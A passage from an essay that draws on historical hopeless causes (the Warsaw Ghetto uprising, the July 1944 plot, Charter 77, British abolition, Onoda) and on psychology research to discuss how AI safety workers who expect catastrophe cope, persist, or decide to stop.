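The fighters' choice also had costs, and a noble reason for doing something doesn't show that it is the best use of the money. An interviewer asked Edelman about prices. A pistol cost between 3,000 and 15,000 zlotys, and getting one Jew out of the ghetto often cost between 2,000 and 5,000. She suggested that the money for one pistol could have hidden one to three people for a month. He answered that nobody had offered them that choice, and added, "Perhaps it was even better that it was not offered."

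### When hopelessness led to resistance

Sociologists used to think that people mostly protest together when they see a political opportunity. *Opportunity, honor, and action in the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising of 1943* (Einwohner, 2003) argues that Warsaw's Jews fought because they had no such opportunity. Once they believed that the Germans would kill them regardless, they no longer had a reason to avoid provoking the Germans, and they came to see fighting as the honorable way to die.

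Her 2022 book *Hope and Honor* draws on about 120 video testimonies to compare Warsaw with the ghettos in Vilna and Łódź, where no collective uprising took place. In a review also titled *Hope and Honor*, Ozacky Stern (2024) explains that the head of Vilna's Jewish council told people they could survive by working, and that most of them opposed armed resistance. Members of the underground fled to the nearby forests and fought there instead. Łódź was isolated from its surroundings, and people there directed much of their resistance at the ghetto's Jewish leader.

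Hope had delayed resistance in Warsaw too. *Our Last Days in the Warsaw Ghetto*, a survivor's memoir published in Commentary, recalls that in January 1943, with rumors of a final deportation everywhere, "the hope continued to plague us". The ghetto's inhabitants had hoped that the Germans would spare them if they obeyed, which gave them a reason not to fight. Their delay therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that people try harder when they think they can succeed. Their hope resembles the false hope in the climate surveys, which was also associated with doing less.

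That hope had some basis in Łódź, where about 70,000 people were still alive in the summer of 1944, when the Soviet army stopped at the Vistula River, roughly 75 miles away. If the army had kept going, historians might now describe the policy of working and waiting as a grim success. The Germans sent most of those people to Auschwitz that August.

Hopelessness wasn't enough to produce an uprising. In *The Phoenix Effect of State Repression*, Finkel (2015) argues that lasting armed resistance also required skills, which people were more likely to have if an earlier regime had persecuted selected groups rather than everyone. His evidence comes from the parts of Poland that the Soviet Union occupied from 1939 to 1941, where Jewish activists learned to work in secret before the Germans arrived. In western Poland, he explains in *Resistance in the ghettoes* (University of Wisconsin–Madison), some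 groups began to organize in 1942 but died before they could learn how.

The findings also depend on people being right about the danger. *Threat Assessment and Collective-Action Emergence* (2011) compares Warsaw and the Sobibór death camp, where Jews revolted, with Łódź and the Bełżec death camp, where they did not. It concludes that mass resistance happened only where people had correctly assessed the threat. The Warsaw activists had reports from people who had escaped Treblinka. Nobody can give an eyewitness report of superintelligence, so people who are certain of doom could feel the same freedom to take risks and be wrong about the danger.

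Even against terrible odds, resistance also saved some lives when people made survival one of their aims and planned for it. The last 237 Jews in the ghetto of Novogrudok, in what is now Belarus, heard about the Warsaw uprising on a smuggled radio. They dug a tunnel more than 250 meters long, voted 165 to 65 to go through with the escape, and crawled out in September 1943. About 170 got away, and most joined Jewish partisans. In the Treblinka revolt that August, about 200 prisoners escaped and the Germans caught and killed around half of them, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Jewish Uprisings in Camps*.

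### Can a doomed fight defend something?

Philosophers who write about self-defense often hold that harming an attacker is justified only if it has a reasonable chance of averting the threat. Applied to the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising, this rule seems to imply that the Jews had no right to kill the Germans who were murdering them, since killing a few Germans would not save the Jews' lives. The philosopher Daniel Statman found that conclusion shocking.

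*Honorable Survivors* (Hereth, 2022) quotes Statman's solution at length. He thinks the rule is sound but that people have misunderstood what the fighters were defending. An aggressor treats his victims as objects. By resisting, they show him, themselves and anyone watching that they are not, and so they protect their honor. A fight for honor can't fail in the way a fight for life can, because the resistance itself achieves the goal.

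Hereth replies with a dilemma. If victims who don't fight back lose their honor, then people should think less of the Jews who went to Treblinka without resisting, and of anyone who doesn't fight off a rapist, which Hereth considers repugnant. But if they keep it, then violence wasn't necessary to protect it, and most philosophers think defensive violence has to be necessary. In *Necessity and Liability*, Bowen similarly asks why hurting the attacker should be the best way to affirm one's honor if a harmless way would do. Statman defended his solution in *Feminism, Honor and Self-Defense* (2023).

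Edelman's later views support Hereth's first point. As a young man he had thought it shameful that the Jews murdered at Chełmno had not resisted. By the 1970s he insisted that those who went quietly to their deaths had died with dignity, and that this was harder than dying while shooting. He also counted keeping a child alive for another hour, or even a minute, as resistance.

Someone can accept Hereth's objection and still keep part of Statman's idea. Fighting may be one good way to affirm one's worth without being the only way, just as giving a speech is one way to honor a dead friend and sitting in silence is another. That claim may be too weak to justify killing, but an alignment researcher needs only a reason to think that her work can achieve something even if humanity dies. Refusing to go along with a reckless project could be such an achievement, and a colleague who leaves to care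 for a parent still loses no honor.

Statman wrote about victims resisting the people who were killing them, so his argument does not support attacking an AI executive to feel less helpless.

### Tresckow and the plot of July 1944

Henning von Tresckow, a German staff officer, had been trying to kill Hitler since at least March 1943, when he got a bomb onto Hitler's plane and it failed to explode. By June 1944 the Allies had landed in Normandy and Germany was clearly losing. Claus von Stauffenberg, who would later plant another bomb, asked Tresckow whether there was still any point in trying.

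According to Fabian von Schlabrendorff, Tresckow's aide and fellow conspirator, Tresckow answered that they must make the attempt at any cost, and that even if it failed, they must try to seize power in Berlin. The practical purpose no longer mattered to him. He wanted the German resistance to have risked everything in front of the world and history.

On July 20, Stauffenberg left a briefcase bomb under a table in Hitler's headquarters. Someone had interrupted him while he was arming it, so he used only one of his two explosive charges. The blast killed four people but not Hitler, and the coup in Berlin collapsed that night. Tresckow killed himself the next day. The Nazis executed around 200 people for their part in the plot and arrested many of the conspirators' relatives.

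The practical stakes were still very large, although Tresckow set them aside. More Germans died in the last ten months of the war than in the nearly five years before the plot, and the death camps were still running. If the coup had ended the war that summer, it might have saved millions of lives. A 5 percent chance of saving two million people would save 100,000 lives on average, far more than were lost because of the attempt. The second charge would probably have killed everyone in the room, so the chance of success may have been much higher than 5 percent.

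His reason and the calculation led to the same act because the gesture he wanted to make was a serious attempt. If he had cared only about how it looked, he could have resigned in public or written a manifesto. People who want to leave a good record can test themselves by asking whether they would still choose the plan if nobody could find out.

The conspirators who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 have a more mixed record than their legend. The historian Christian Gerlach has argued that several of them, including Henning von Tresckow, had earlier taken part in a murderous campaign against partisans and civilians in the Soviet Union. Their bravery in the plot does not settle how to judge their lives as a whole.

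### Causes that looked lost and were won

In January 1977, about 240 Czechoslovaks signed Charter 77, which asked the communist government to respect human rights it had already promised to respect. One of its first spokesmen, the philosopher Jan Patočka, died that March after long police interrogations. Václav Havel, another spokesman, later spent almost four years in prison. After more than a decade, fewer than 2,000 of the country's 15 million people had signed.

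Havel didn't predict victory, and his idea of hope didn't require it. In his 1978 essay *The Power of the Powerless*, he described a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his shop window to avoid trouble. Passersby hardly read it, but it helps persuade them that everyone else conforms. If he took the sign down, he would lose his job, but he would also show that people could refuse to conform. In November 1989, after police beat student demonstrators in Prague, huge crowds filled the streets. Havel became president on December 29.

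The economist Timur Kuran tried to explain why almost nobody saw this coming in *Now Out of Never* (1991). People living under a dictatorship hide what they think, so even those who hate the government don't know how many others do. Each person will protest only if enough others already are, and that threshold varies. The table, based on his example of a society of ten people, lists the share of the population that has to be protesting before each of them will join.

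| Thresholds of the ten people (%) | How many end up protesting |
|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
| 0, **10**, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 |
| 0, **10**, **30**, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 2 |

In the first row, one person protests alone, and the next two are waiting for a second protester. In the second row, one of those two has become slightly bolder and joins. That makes two protesters, which brings in the third person, and so on until only one person holds out. In the third row, the second person is just as bold but the third has become more cautious, so the protest stops at two. An observer who could see only public behavior would see one protester in the first row and have no idea how close the society was to a revolution. Kuran cites a survey taken four months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which only 5 percent of East Germans said that a year earlier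 they had expected such a revolution.

His theory gives campaigners a reason not to treat public silence as proof that they will lose. It could apply to AI companies, where employees may keep their doubts to themselves because their colleagues seem untroubled. When Evan Hubinger publicly backed Jacob Coxon's warning, he may have made it easier for others at Anthropic to speak. But the theory doesn't imply that a revolution is coming. The Chinese government crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square five months before the crowds gathered in Prague. The theory also applies only to people's decisions. A change in public opinion can't fix a method for aligning superintelligence that doesn't work, though it might persuade people not to build the system.

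The British campaign against the slave trade took longer and had more public setbacks. Twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded its committee in a London printing shop in May 1787. The trade was legal and profitable, and merchants and planters had powerful friends in Parliament. The committee attacked the trade before slavery itself because that seemed more achievable, although one member, Granville Sharp, wanted to oppose both.

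The British campaigners against the slave trade did not expect to fail, and at first they had little reason to. By 1792 about 390,000 people had signed petitions, and the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually. Then the House of Lords stalled the measure, war broke out with France, and many people came to associate reform with revolution. An abolition bill failed by four votes in 1796, when several of its supporters were reportedly at the opera. By then Thomas Clarkson, who had traveled some 35,000 miles gathering evidence, had withdrawn from the campaign with his health ruined.

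He returned about ten years later, by which time the campaign had a better plan. The lawyer James Stephen proposed stopping British ships from supplying slaves to the colonies of France and its allies. This looked like an ordinary war measure, but it would end much of the British slave trade. Parliament passed it in 1806, and the next year the Commons voted 283 to 16 to abolish the rest. The committee's stubbornness kept its cause alive, but winning also took a new tactic and the help of someone who had taken a decade off. Enslaved people had also changed the debate, above all through their revolt in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti.

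### Onoda's thirty-year war

The Japanese army sent Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda to the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944. His commander told him to fight a guerrilla war, never to kill himself, and to wait however many years it took for the army to return. He obeyed until March 1974.

In October 1945, Onoda and three companions found a leaflet announcing that the war was over, and decided it was a trick. Planes later dropped letters and photographs from their families, and search parties left newspapers. Onoda's brother called to him through a loudspeaker, but Onoda decided he was an impostor. He had learned that Japan would fight to the last person, so when he found signs that the country was alive and prosperous, he concluded that it couldn't have lost.

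One of Onoda's companions, Yuichi Akatsu, walked away and surrendered in 1950, and the others became more careful as a result. Police or soldiers killed the other two, the second in 1972. Onoda's group killed as many as 30 islanders, many of them farmers. Onoda gave up only when his former commander, by then a bookseller, flew to the island and read him an order to stop.

Onoda had most of the qualities that people admire in the other cases, including courage, loyalty, patience and skill. But the Warsaw fighters were certain they would lose and were right about the danger, while Onoda believed his side would come back and explained away every sign that it wouldn't. A pessimist about AI can make the same mistake by treating good news as propaganda and every colleague who becomes less worried as a traitor, which makes it impossible to learn that the danger has passed.

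His victims had no say in his mission. If a researcher wastes ten years on a useless theory, she mainly harms herself and her funders. But if her work puts other people at risk, she needs much stronger evidence that it is still worthwhile, and someone outside the project should be able to check that evidence.

### Why remembered cases mislead

These cases don't show how often persistence succeeds. Suppose 1,000 groups each take up a cause with a 2 percent chance of success. About 20 will win. If historians write books about those 20 and the ten most dramatic defeats, someone who reads all 30 books will see hopeless causes succeed two-thirds of the time. The reader won't hear of the other 970 groups, or of people who sensibly gave up and did something more useful.

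Who survives affects how even a single event is remembered. None of the ŻZW fighters at Muranowski Square, where the Germans suffered their heaviest losses, lived to describe it. Lehnstaedt explains that the memories of ŻOB's survivors therefore dominated later accounts, and that ŻZW's political heirs responded with myths of their own, including a commander who never existed. The Warsaw underground had itself been encouraged by a rumor of a successful revolt in Novogrudok that never happened.

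Once a cause has won, it also looks more hopeless than it did at the time, because long odds make a better story. The British abolitionists had widespread support within five years of starting their campaign. Anyone who cites them as proof that a 1 percent chance is worth pursuing must first show that their chance was ever that low.

The cases are more useful for narrower purposes. They show that people can do careful, cooperative work for years without expecting to win, which the short experiments couldn't show. They also reveal particular mistakes, such as preparing no escape route or rejecting every piece of contrary evidence, that a person can learn from without knowing how common they are.

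### If nobody is left to remember

Nearly everyone in these stories was acting partly for an audience. Tresckow wanted history to see that Germans had resisted. Statman quotes a leader of the ghetto resistance who said they were fighting for "three lines in history". In September 1944 Zalman Gradowski, a prisoner at Auschwitz-Birkenau who helped organize a revolt there, buried a message near the crematoria. He began it "Dear finder", told the reader to search the ground for more documents, and asked future generations to judge by them.

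Gradowski had lost all hope for himself and his companions, but he could still assume that someone would find his writings. After human extinction, no one would be left to find anything. An AI safety worker motivated mainly by the judgment of history is therefore still relying on humanity's survival. People would remember the effort only if it succeeded, if someone else's did, or if the danger turned out to be smaller than the worker feared.

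Failed attempts in these cases also helped other people later. About four months after the Warsaw uprising failed, some 170 people in Novogrudok escaped, partly because they had heard about the uprising. Smaller failures in AI safety can still help in this way, for example if a company ignores a warning and the public outcry leads to a better law, but a failure that killed everyone could not.

Some of the fighters' reasons would hold even in that case. On the second day of the uprising, Lubetkin found a rabbi she knew holding a Passover seder in a bunker. Many people in the ghetto had resented the underground for putting them in danger, but the rabbi interrupted the service, put his hand on her head and blessed her, and said he wished they had done this earlier. That would have mattered to both of them even if no historian had recorded it, just as one more hour of life would have mattered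 to the child Edelman had in mind.

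## Carrying on from day to day: what AI safety workers say they do

People who expect an AI catastrophe may have to live with that expectation for years while they pay rent, raise children and answer email. Since 2022, some of them have described how they manage. Their accounts show what particular people have been able to do, but people whose methods failed are less likely to write guides, and nobody has compared these methods with each other or with doing nothing.

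Bloom's *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* offered advice for the first few weeks. He told readers to work out what they themselves expected before reacting to anyone else's alarm, to take months to absorb the news if they needed to, and to accept that they might not be able to help yet. He also warned against taking political action alone. If 20 people independently consider the same harmful plan, and each has a 5 percent chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 64 percent.

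Forming one's own view is harder than it sounds. One reader found the arguments for doom persuasive but suspected that reading the right blogs could make them feel the same about hyperinflation or animal suffering.

### Making room for dread

By 2025 Bloom thought his first guide was sound but didn't really explain how to live while expecting to lose everyone. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, he adapted ideas from acceptance and commitment therapy and related treatments, which teach people to tolerate painful feelings instead of fighting them. He accepts the feeling but not the situation that causes it. He allows himself to change a painful feeling mainly by making his beliefs more accurate or by changing the world. He rules out believing something false, or distracting himself so much that he handles the danger less well.

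He also tries to wait before acting on a feeling. Suppose the researcher who builds tests for deception wakes at three in the morning, frightened by news of a powerful new system, and wants to email her managers at once. On Bloom's approach, she would let herself feel afraid and decide at breakfast whether the email would help. He finds that when he stops fighting such feelings, they often fade on their own. But he admits that someone who accepts a feeling only to get rid of it is still fighting it.

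The other half of his method is to keep pursuing whatever is valuable. He calls enjoying things now "harvesting" and preparing for the future "sowing". Most of the possible value lies in the future, but he harvests some now because people need pleasure and rest to work well, because the future may not come, and because he might otherwise forget what he is trying to save. He argues that losing most of what is valuable is no reason to discard the rest, just as someone who lost $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire wouldn't burn the last thousand. He also protects time for playful, curiosity-driven thinking because he thinks it can lead people to things they miss when thinking urgently. Weick's theory that alarm makes people fall back on old habits gives this some support.

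A commenter thought the guide sounded compulsive, as if Bloom kept rearranging the same thoughts about doom in the hope that one version would change how he felt. The commenter recommended a standard treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people face a feared thought without performing the ritual that relieves it. In this case, the exercise might be to spend a few minutes privately imagining that p(doom) is close to zero. Bloom recommends the same therapy to people who can think of nothing but doom, but he would have them face the thought of doom.

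The right exercise presumably depends on what a person is avoiding. Someone who changes the subject whenever AI comes up may need to face the danger, while someone who rereads forecasts 50 times a day may be more afraid to stop thinking about it. A therapist is better placed to tell which problem a person has than the person is.

### How long to look

Bloom calls himself a "Looker". He thinks most people spend far too little time looking at the danger, so he would rather err by looking too much, even if it hurts him.

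Michelle Hutchinson is more cautious. In *Feelings about the end of the world* (Hutchinson, 2026), addressed to fellow effective altruists, she writes that the prospect of a century's changes in a single year terrifies her, but much less than the thought that her son might not reach adulthood. She studies how AI might develop and wants a concrete picture of the dangers, but she worries that dwelling on the possibility of her son's death will break her. She reminds herself that her duty is to improve the world, not to feel its sadness. She compares this to measuring the sun's brightness with instruments instead of going blind by staring at it.

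Bloom mainly objects to people who never think about the danger. Hutchinson does think about it, but they disagree about whether a person also has to feel it. Hutchinson's approach should be enough to keep a forecast accurate, since a researcher can revise her estimate every month without imagining people dying. It may be less effective at getting someone to make a painful decision, and Hutchinson accepts that some people become more motivated when they explore their feelings.

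A friend comforted her by pointing out that AI will lengthen her son's life on average, because he could live so much longer if things go well. But his average lifespan can rise without making him any less likely to die young. If he had a 30 percent chance of dying young and a 70 percent chance of living for 1,000 years, his average lifespan would be over 700 years.

Hutchinson also describes how people around her react. One compares his life to crossing a very high glass bridge, where everything seems normal until he looks down. Another was depressed for a couple of months after AI progress sped up. A third expects doom but stays calm by thinking "we will win". Bloom would worry about that last method. He recalls Yudkowsky claiming that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70 percent chance of success, and he suspects that some people who say their chance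 is 3 percent have let themselves feel that it is much higher. The 70 percent figure is doubtful, since Atkinson's students did best when their chance of winning was between a third and a half. But asking people who say 3 percent to bet on it would be an easy way to check for the problem Bloom describes.

In *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, Bloom discusses a writer named Sarah who moves between a slow world and a fast one. In the slow world, she can let a day slip by because there will always be more. In the fast world, only a few years are left, and she can bear to be there for minutes or hours at a time. She advises people to work in the fast world but not to live in it, and admits that this is a kind of denial. Bloom thinks it is fine to put feelings aside for an afternoon but bad to try to avoid them altogether.

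### Calm work on something that may be futile

Duncan Sabien wrote *A Way To Be Okay* for people who had found no way to cope with existential dread. He offered his method as one among several, and believed it didn't require him to deceive himself or shut down parts of himself. Bloom says it largely consists of living by one's values whatever the situation. A reader thought one version of this was self-deceptive, and Bloom guesses that the reader objected to redefining victory after learning that one can't win. Bloom answers that doom may change a person's strategy but shouldn't change what they value. A researcher can be satisfied that she acted on her values this week and still care very much whether people survive.

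Gretta Duleba wrote *Another Way to Be Okay* alongside Sabien's essay and in collaboration with him, for readers who were "pretty freaked out". Bloom recommends its advice on grieving, and says it shares his emphasis on acceptance and on continuing to act. But in *For every ailment under the sun*, a speech for the Secular Solstice, Duleba says she finds it hard to look straight at the possible end of humanity without crumpling, and easy to panic or look away.

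Johannes Mayer reported being at peace while thinking about doom, without ignoring the danger or redefining success. He claimed that people can work hard to prevent doom even if they believe nothing they do will make a difference. He thinks they have to stop wanting the doominess to go away and stop grasping at faint hopes. He pointed out that many people enjoy survival games in which every player eventually dies, though he conceded that those players can see how long they have lasted.

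One reader objected that nobody should work on something they think has no chance of helping. Mayer agreed that people should choose the work most likely to help. He had used the hopeless case because anyone who can stay calm in it should be able to stay calm when the odds are better.

That answers the part of the objection about mood. But calm could also make it easier to continue a useless project, because frustration is one thing that prompts people to ask whether their work is achieving anything. Bloom isn't sure he wants to be at peace, since feeling bad seems appropriate when the world is in a bad state. A parent who replied to Mayer preferred righteous anger at the people creating the risk, and thought it could help turn the public against dangerous technology. The parent admitted that anger can also bias people's judgment and provoke violence.

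### Deciding to stay sane

Journalists sometimes ask Yudkowsky how he is coping with the end of the world. In December 2025 he gave a longer answer than usual and described three methods. The first is that, as a fiction writer, he refuses to play the clichéd character who goes mad as doom approaches.

Yudkowsky's second method is to remember that the end of the world is not about him. Long before the current AI boom, he met someone who believed they were about to build artificial general intelligence. After talking to Yudkowsky, this person began agonizing over having nearly destroyed the world. They had never been close to building it, but Yudkowsky thought the agonizing would have been a mistake even if they had been, because it still made the story about them. He had spent his own teenage years trying to speed up the development of self-improving AI. When he decided this was wrong, he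 reviewed his errors, changed how he worked and got on with the problem, without making a show of regret.

The third method is simply to decide to stay sane, which depends on distinguishing a plan from a prediction. When Yudkowsky has trouble getting out of bed, he can picture himself getting up in a few moments and let the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, without persuading himself that he is more likely to get up than his past record suggests. He thinks that some people break down partly because they keep telling themselves that anyone would, and that this expectation works as an instruction, so he doesn't give himself that instruction.

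Similarly, before the researcher opens the results of an important test, she can plan to call a colleague and rerun the test if the results are bad. She doesn't have to believe the results will be good, or even be sure she will keep to the plan. This is more honest than telling herself "we will win", because it doesn't require her to change her forecast.

Yudkowsky recommended medication for people whose trouble comes from brain chemistry. Raymond Arnold, who had asked him to write the essay, said that the question "have you considered just… not doing that?" had helped him become less melodramatic. Another reader said that nothing in the essay seemed to help with his kind of anxiety. He had been sleeping badly without noticing why, so he wasn't playing a tragic role. His girlfriend suggested that the cause might be *The Precipice*, a book about extinction risks that he was reading before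 bed. He stopped reading it and slept well again.

Kaj Sotala had objected that people also need to know what a sane response would be. Another commenter added that the worst failures may be quiet ones, and suggested that Yudkowsky's contempt for journalists might make him miss a chance to influence someone who was sincerely worried. Yudkowsky replied that he treats worried journalists differently. The point about quiet failures still holds, because a researcher can avoid drama without behaving sensibly, for example by going calmly to work every day on a project that stopped being useful last year.

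### "You will be OK"

Later that month, a student about to turn 20 wrote on LessWrong about finding everything both hopeless and extremely urgent. The student worked long hours on AI safety, had stopped going to lectures, and did not know whether they would live to 30. Many readers in their teens and twenties replied that they felt the same.

Their replies worried Boaz Barak, a computer scientist in his fifties who works on alignment at OpenAI. In *You will be OK*, he argued that people who can't control the probability X of doom should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X. Americans and Russians went about their lives during the Cold War despite a real chance of nuclear war. He said people should take sensible precautions, as they do when they wear a seatbelt, and then put the danger out of their minds. He thinks even people whose job is to reduce X will do it better if they don't worry all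 the time.

Several readers objected to the title, and on January 1, 2026, Barak explained that he meant it both as a prediction and as a working hypothesis. He predicted that AI will most likely improve most people's lives enormously. His working hypothesis was that people should live from day to day as if they will be OK, whether or not they will. A commenter made much the same distinction as Yudkowsky had, pointing out that "you will be OK" states a fact while most of the essay recommends a plan.

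A MIRI employee told Barak that uncertainty was "not a comfort; it's the heart of the problem". In an ordinary bad economy, young people can lower their expectations and improve their lives a little. But if nobody can rule out either very slow automation or the end of most jobs, young people would have to prepare for both, and few can. They can't follow expert advice either, because the experts disagree. Barak answered that AI will probably turn out either well for nearly everyone or badly for nearly everyone. That is little help to a student, who has to choose a degree before knowing which will happen.

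Another young reader compared Barak to someone on a hill telling a seaside village that it will be fine as a tsunami approaches. Barak agreed that he was materially comfortable, but said that if the danger is extinction, he is on the same beach, standing on a two-inch mound of sand. Both comparisons are fair, because his savings would protect him from unemployment but not from a hostile superintelligence.

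A former hospice worker remembered that the most peaceful patients were usually those who had fully accepted that they were dying, and thought Barak was encouraging denial. Barak considered the comparison far too pessimistic. The student then explained that the original essay was not meant to sound resigned, and that people can absorb the danger deeply and still be productive, happy and sane. Barak agreed, although he is much more optimistic. Another participant, who thinks AI is more likely than not to kill everyone, found that feeling the danger deeply got in the way of preventing it.

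### Planning for a future that may not come

AI safety workers disagree more about how to spend the next few years. *Dying with Whimsy* puts the chance of doom at 50 percent and predicts radical change within one to four years. It recommends useful work, even if the effect seems marginal, and real breaks for anyone who might be burning out. It also tells readers to go on the trip, sing karaoke and wear cat ears, but not to risk their lives, since things might still turn out fine. A commenter liked the attitude but thought that talking as if doom were nearly certain could do harm.

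*Today might be my last birthday* comes from the same fear, and tries to persuade readers that superintelligence could kill everyone. The writer, who turned 26 in the spring of 2026, takes some hope from the dozens of congressional offices that have discussed the danger, and thinks there are between six months and three years left to convince everyone else. A cybersecurity worker replied that broad superhuman AI was highly unlikely within two years. The writer had changed the opening because two of three early readers thought it sounded suicidal. That is a good reason for people who talk this way to be explicit about what they mean, and for their friends to ask.

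Some people worried about AI have stopped paying into a pension or put off having another child. Others still save for retirement but spend more time with friends. Barak's working hypothesis is most useful for choices that require little sacrifice now and would matter a lot if people survive, such as looking after one's health or staying out of debt. It is less useful when preparing for the future means giving up a lot in the present. A researcher who thinks humanity has a 5 percent chance of surviving has a good reason to visit her parents this year, even if it means putting less into her pension.

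People with the same forecast may make different decisions about having a child if they disagree about whether a short, happy life is worth starting. Bloom became a parent in 2024, when he already thought doom was likely. When Hutchinson gets too caught up in her fear, she reminds herself that her son is a happy child, and that it is good he has been alive at all.

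## Deciding when to persist, change the plan or stop

A researcher who has learned to live with a grim forecast still has to decide whether to spend another year on the same project. If she expects the project to fail, she may not even be able to sincerely resolve to do it.

### Resolving to do what one will probably fail to do

In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), the philosopher Berislav Marušić asks what people should believe when they promise to do something that people like them often fail to do, such as quitting smoking. They seem insincere if they believe they will probably fail, but irrational if they believe they will succeed despite the evidence.

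Promising only to try doesn't solve the problem. In *evidence agency and bad faith*, Marušić told Marshall that "I promise to try to be faithful to you" sounds insincere. Nothing can prevent a person from being faithful, so promising only to try suggests that they might stop trying. *Promising to Try* (2015) presents his argument as a dilemma: a promise to try either commits someone to resisting temptation, in which case it goes against the evidence as much as the original promise did, or it is too weak.

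Marušić responds by distinguishing deciding from predicting. Suppose a runner has an 80 percent chance of winning a place in a marathon by lottery, and people like her finish 80 percent of the time. She can only predict whether she will get a place. But barring injury, finishing is up to her, so she can decide to finish because she has good reasons to, and believe that she will. She can use the 20 percent dropout rate to judge how hard she needs to train. If she treated her choice as something to predict, she would be denying her freedom, which Marušić compares to what Sartre called bad faith.

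An alignment researcher can resolve in this way to check her results every Friday. But humanity's survival and her managers' response to a warning are largely outside her control, like a lottery, so Marušić's argument doesn't justify believing that either will go well. He accepts that people can promise only to try when something outside their control might stop them, but warns that such a promise can also let them pass off a choice not to follow through as bad luck.

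Even when something is up to her, other people may need a forecast. If she has missed seven of her last ten deadlines, she has reason to work harder on the next one because it will be difficult, and also to tell her colleagues not to rely on it because she will probably miss it.

### Asking for more evidence before giving up

In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) doubt that Marušić's solution covers many long projects. Marušić counts something as up to a person if she won't fail as long as she keeps trying. A new doctoral student doesn't know whether her degree meets this condition. Morton and Paul think she can commit to it sincerely while believing only that success is possible.

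In "Grit", Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul try to explain why people shouldn't quit as soon as another career looks more promising. Most difficult projects go through periods when the prospects look poor, and people who always switched at those times would finish very little. Morton and Paul argue that commitment can raise a person's evidential threshold, the strength of the evidence she needs before she changes her mind. In their view, the same evidence often allows more than one reasonable conclusion, and within those limits people can use the standard that best serves their goals. A student who hasn't chosen a subject might rule out English after one disastrous paper. Once she has committed to physics, she can reasonably wait for more than one bad exam before deciding she isn't good enough.

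She still has to take the bad exam seriously by changing how she studies and keeping track of further failures. If she keeps failing, she should lower her expectations sharply. Her commitment also doesn't justify ignoring what she already knew. An adult who has tried many times to run a mile in under ten minutes and always failed can't reasonably expect a world-class running career just because they've resolved to have one.

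Morton and Paul prefer this to Pettit's advice to keep "two sets of books", an honest forecast and a more hopeful attitude that guides action. They compare the hopeful attitude to trusting a ladder one believes is unsound. They think hope makes most sense in trials such as serious illness, where people have no good alternative. Someone who works on AI safety usually has a good alternative, even if it is only a different project.

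This account has limits when the outcome depends mostly on other people. It lets a researcher be slower to give up her belief about what her own effort can achieve, because a passing loss of confidence might make her quit too soon. But her commitment won't make companies and governments more cooperative, so when she estimates the chance of a treaty, she should change her mind as readily as an outsider would.

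A physics student gets exam results every few months, so even if she needs a lot of evidence before she will quit, repeated poor results will eventually provide it. But an alignment researcher who accepts only failure on a real superintelligence as proof that her method doesn't work will never have that proof in time to use it.

Morton and Paul add that a high threshold suits people who can recover from failure. A low-income student who refuses to drop a class and then fails it could lose his funding and have to leave college. Similarly, a researcher living on a one-year grant may need to react to bad results sooner than a tenured professor.

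### Who does better after letting go

Some psychologists study goal disengagement, which means withdrawing effort and commitment from a goal one can't reach. They distinguish it from goal reengagement, which means finding a new goal and starting work on it. *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which people said how easily they generally did each.

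The first study covered 115 American undergraduates. Those who let go of goals easily reported less stress and fewer intrusive thoughts about their problems. Those who readily found new goals reported the same, and also a much stronger sense of purpose. The link between finding new goals and lower stress was strongest among students who had trouble letting go of old ones.

The second study compared 62 young adults in Montreal with 58 people aged 55 to 89. Older people who let go of goals easily but struggled to find new ones had particularly low well-being. Wrosch and colleagues suggest that such people might be better off keeping an unattainable goal than having nothing to pursue.

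The third study included 20 parents of children undergoing cancer treatment and 25 parents of healthy children. Among the parents of sick children, those who found it easier to let go of goals and take up new ones had fewer symptoms of depression. Among the other parents, neither ability made much difference. The researchers were thinking of parents letting go of careers, routines and hobbies that the illness had disrupted, not of parents giving up on their children. Similarly, an alignment researcher can give up her hopes of promotion, or a favorite method, without giving up on protecting humanity.

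All three studies questioned people only once, so feeling well may make it easier to let go, rather than the reverse. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) combined 235 studies and found a modest benefit.

| | Correlation with distress | Correlation with well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Letting go of a goal | −0.12 | −0.03 (not distinguishable from zero) |
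| Taking up a new goal | −0.21 | 0.26 |

Riddell and colleagues rated the evidence as low to moderate in quality. Other results are less encouraging. In *Situational and Dispositional Goal Adjustment* (2013), people who had more fully let go of a specific blocked goal became more depressed over time. *Regoaling*, a paper on parents of seriously ill children, notes that taking up new goals has sometimes been associated with more distress.

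These studies measured how people felt, so they can't show whether leaving a project was right for the cause. But they suggest looking for the next project before leaving the current one. *You have to let go sometimes* describes an experiment in which optimistic people gave up on unsolvable anagrams faster if they had another task to turn to.

### Staying too long

People also make the opposite mistake, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students played an executive who had to divide research money between two parts of a company. Some had chosen which part to fund in an earlier round, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. Students who had made the choice themselves and learned that it had turned out badly gave that part an average of about $13 million of the next $20 million. The other groups gave an average of about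 $8 million to $9.5 million.

Nobody told the students the right amount to spend, but having made the first choice was no reason to spend more. They may have wanted to prove they had been right. Onoda had a far stronger reason to want to prove himself right, after years of killing islanders for a war that was over. Someone who has left a good career for AI safety and persuaded friends to follow may also find it painful to admit that a method has failed.

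High stakes make it harder to stop a project, because "this is too important to give up" sounds like a reason to continue. The importance of human survival is a reason to work on it, but is not evidence that this particular project helps. A researcher can ask whether she would take over the project today if a stranger had done all the work so far.

Escalation can feel just like the patience that Morton and Paul defend. To help tell them apart, she can check whether she decided how much failure to tolerate before or after she saw the results.

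### Leaving a plan, a role or the goal

People who say they are thinking of giving up may mean quite different things, and each calls for different evidence.

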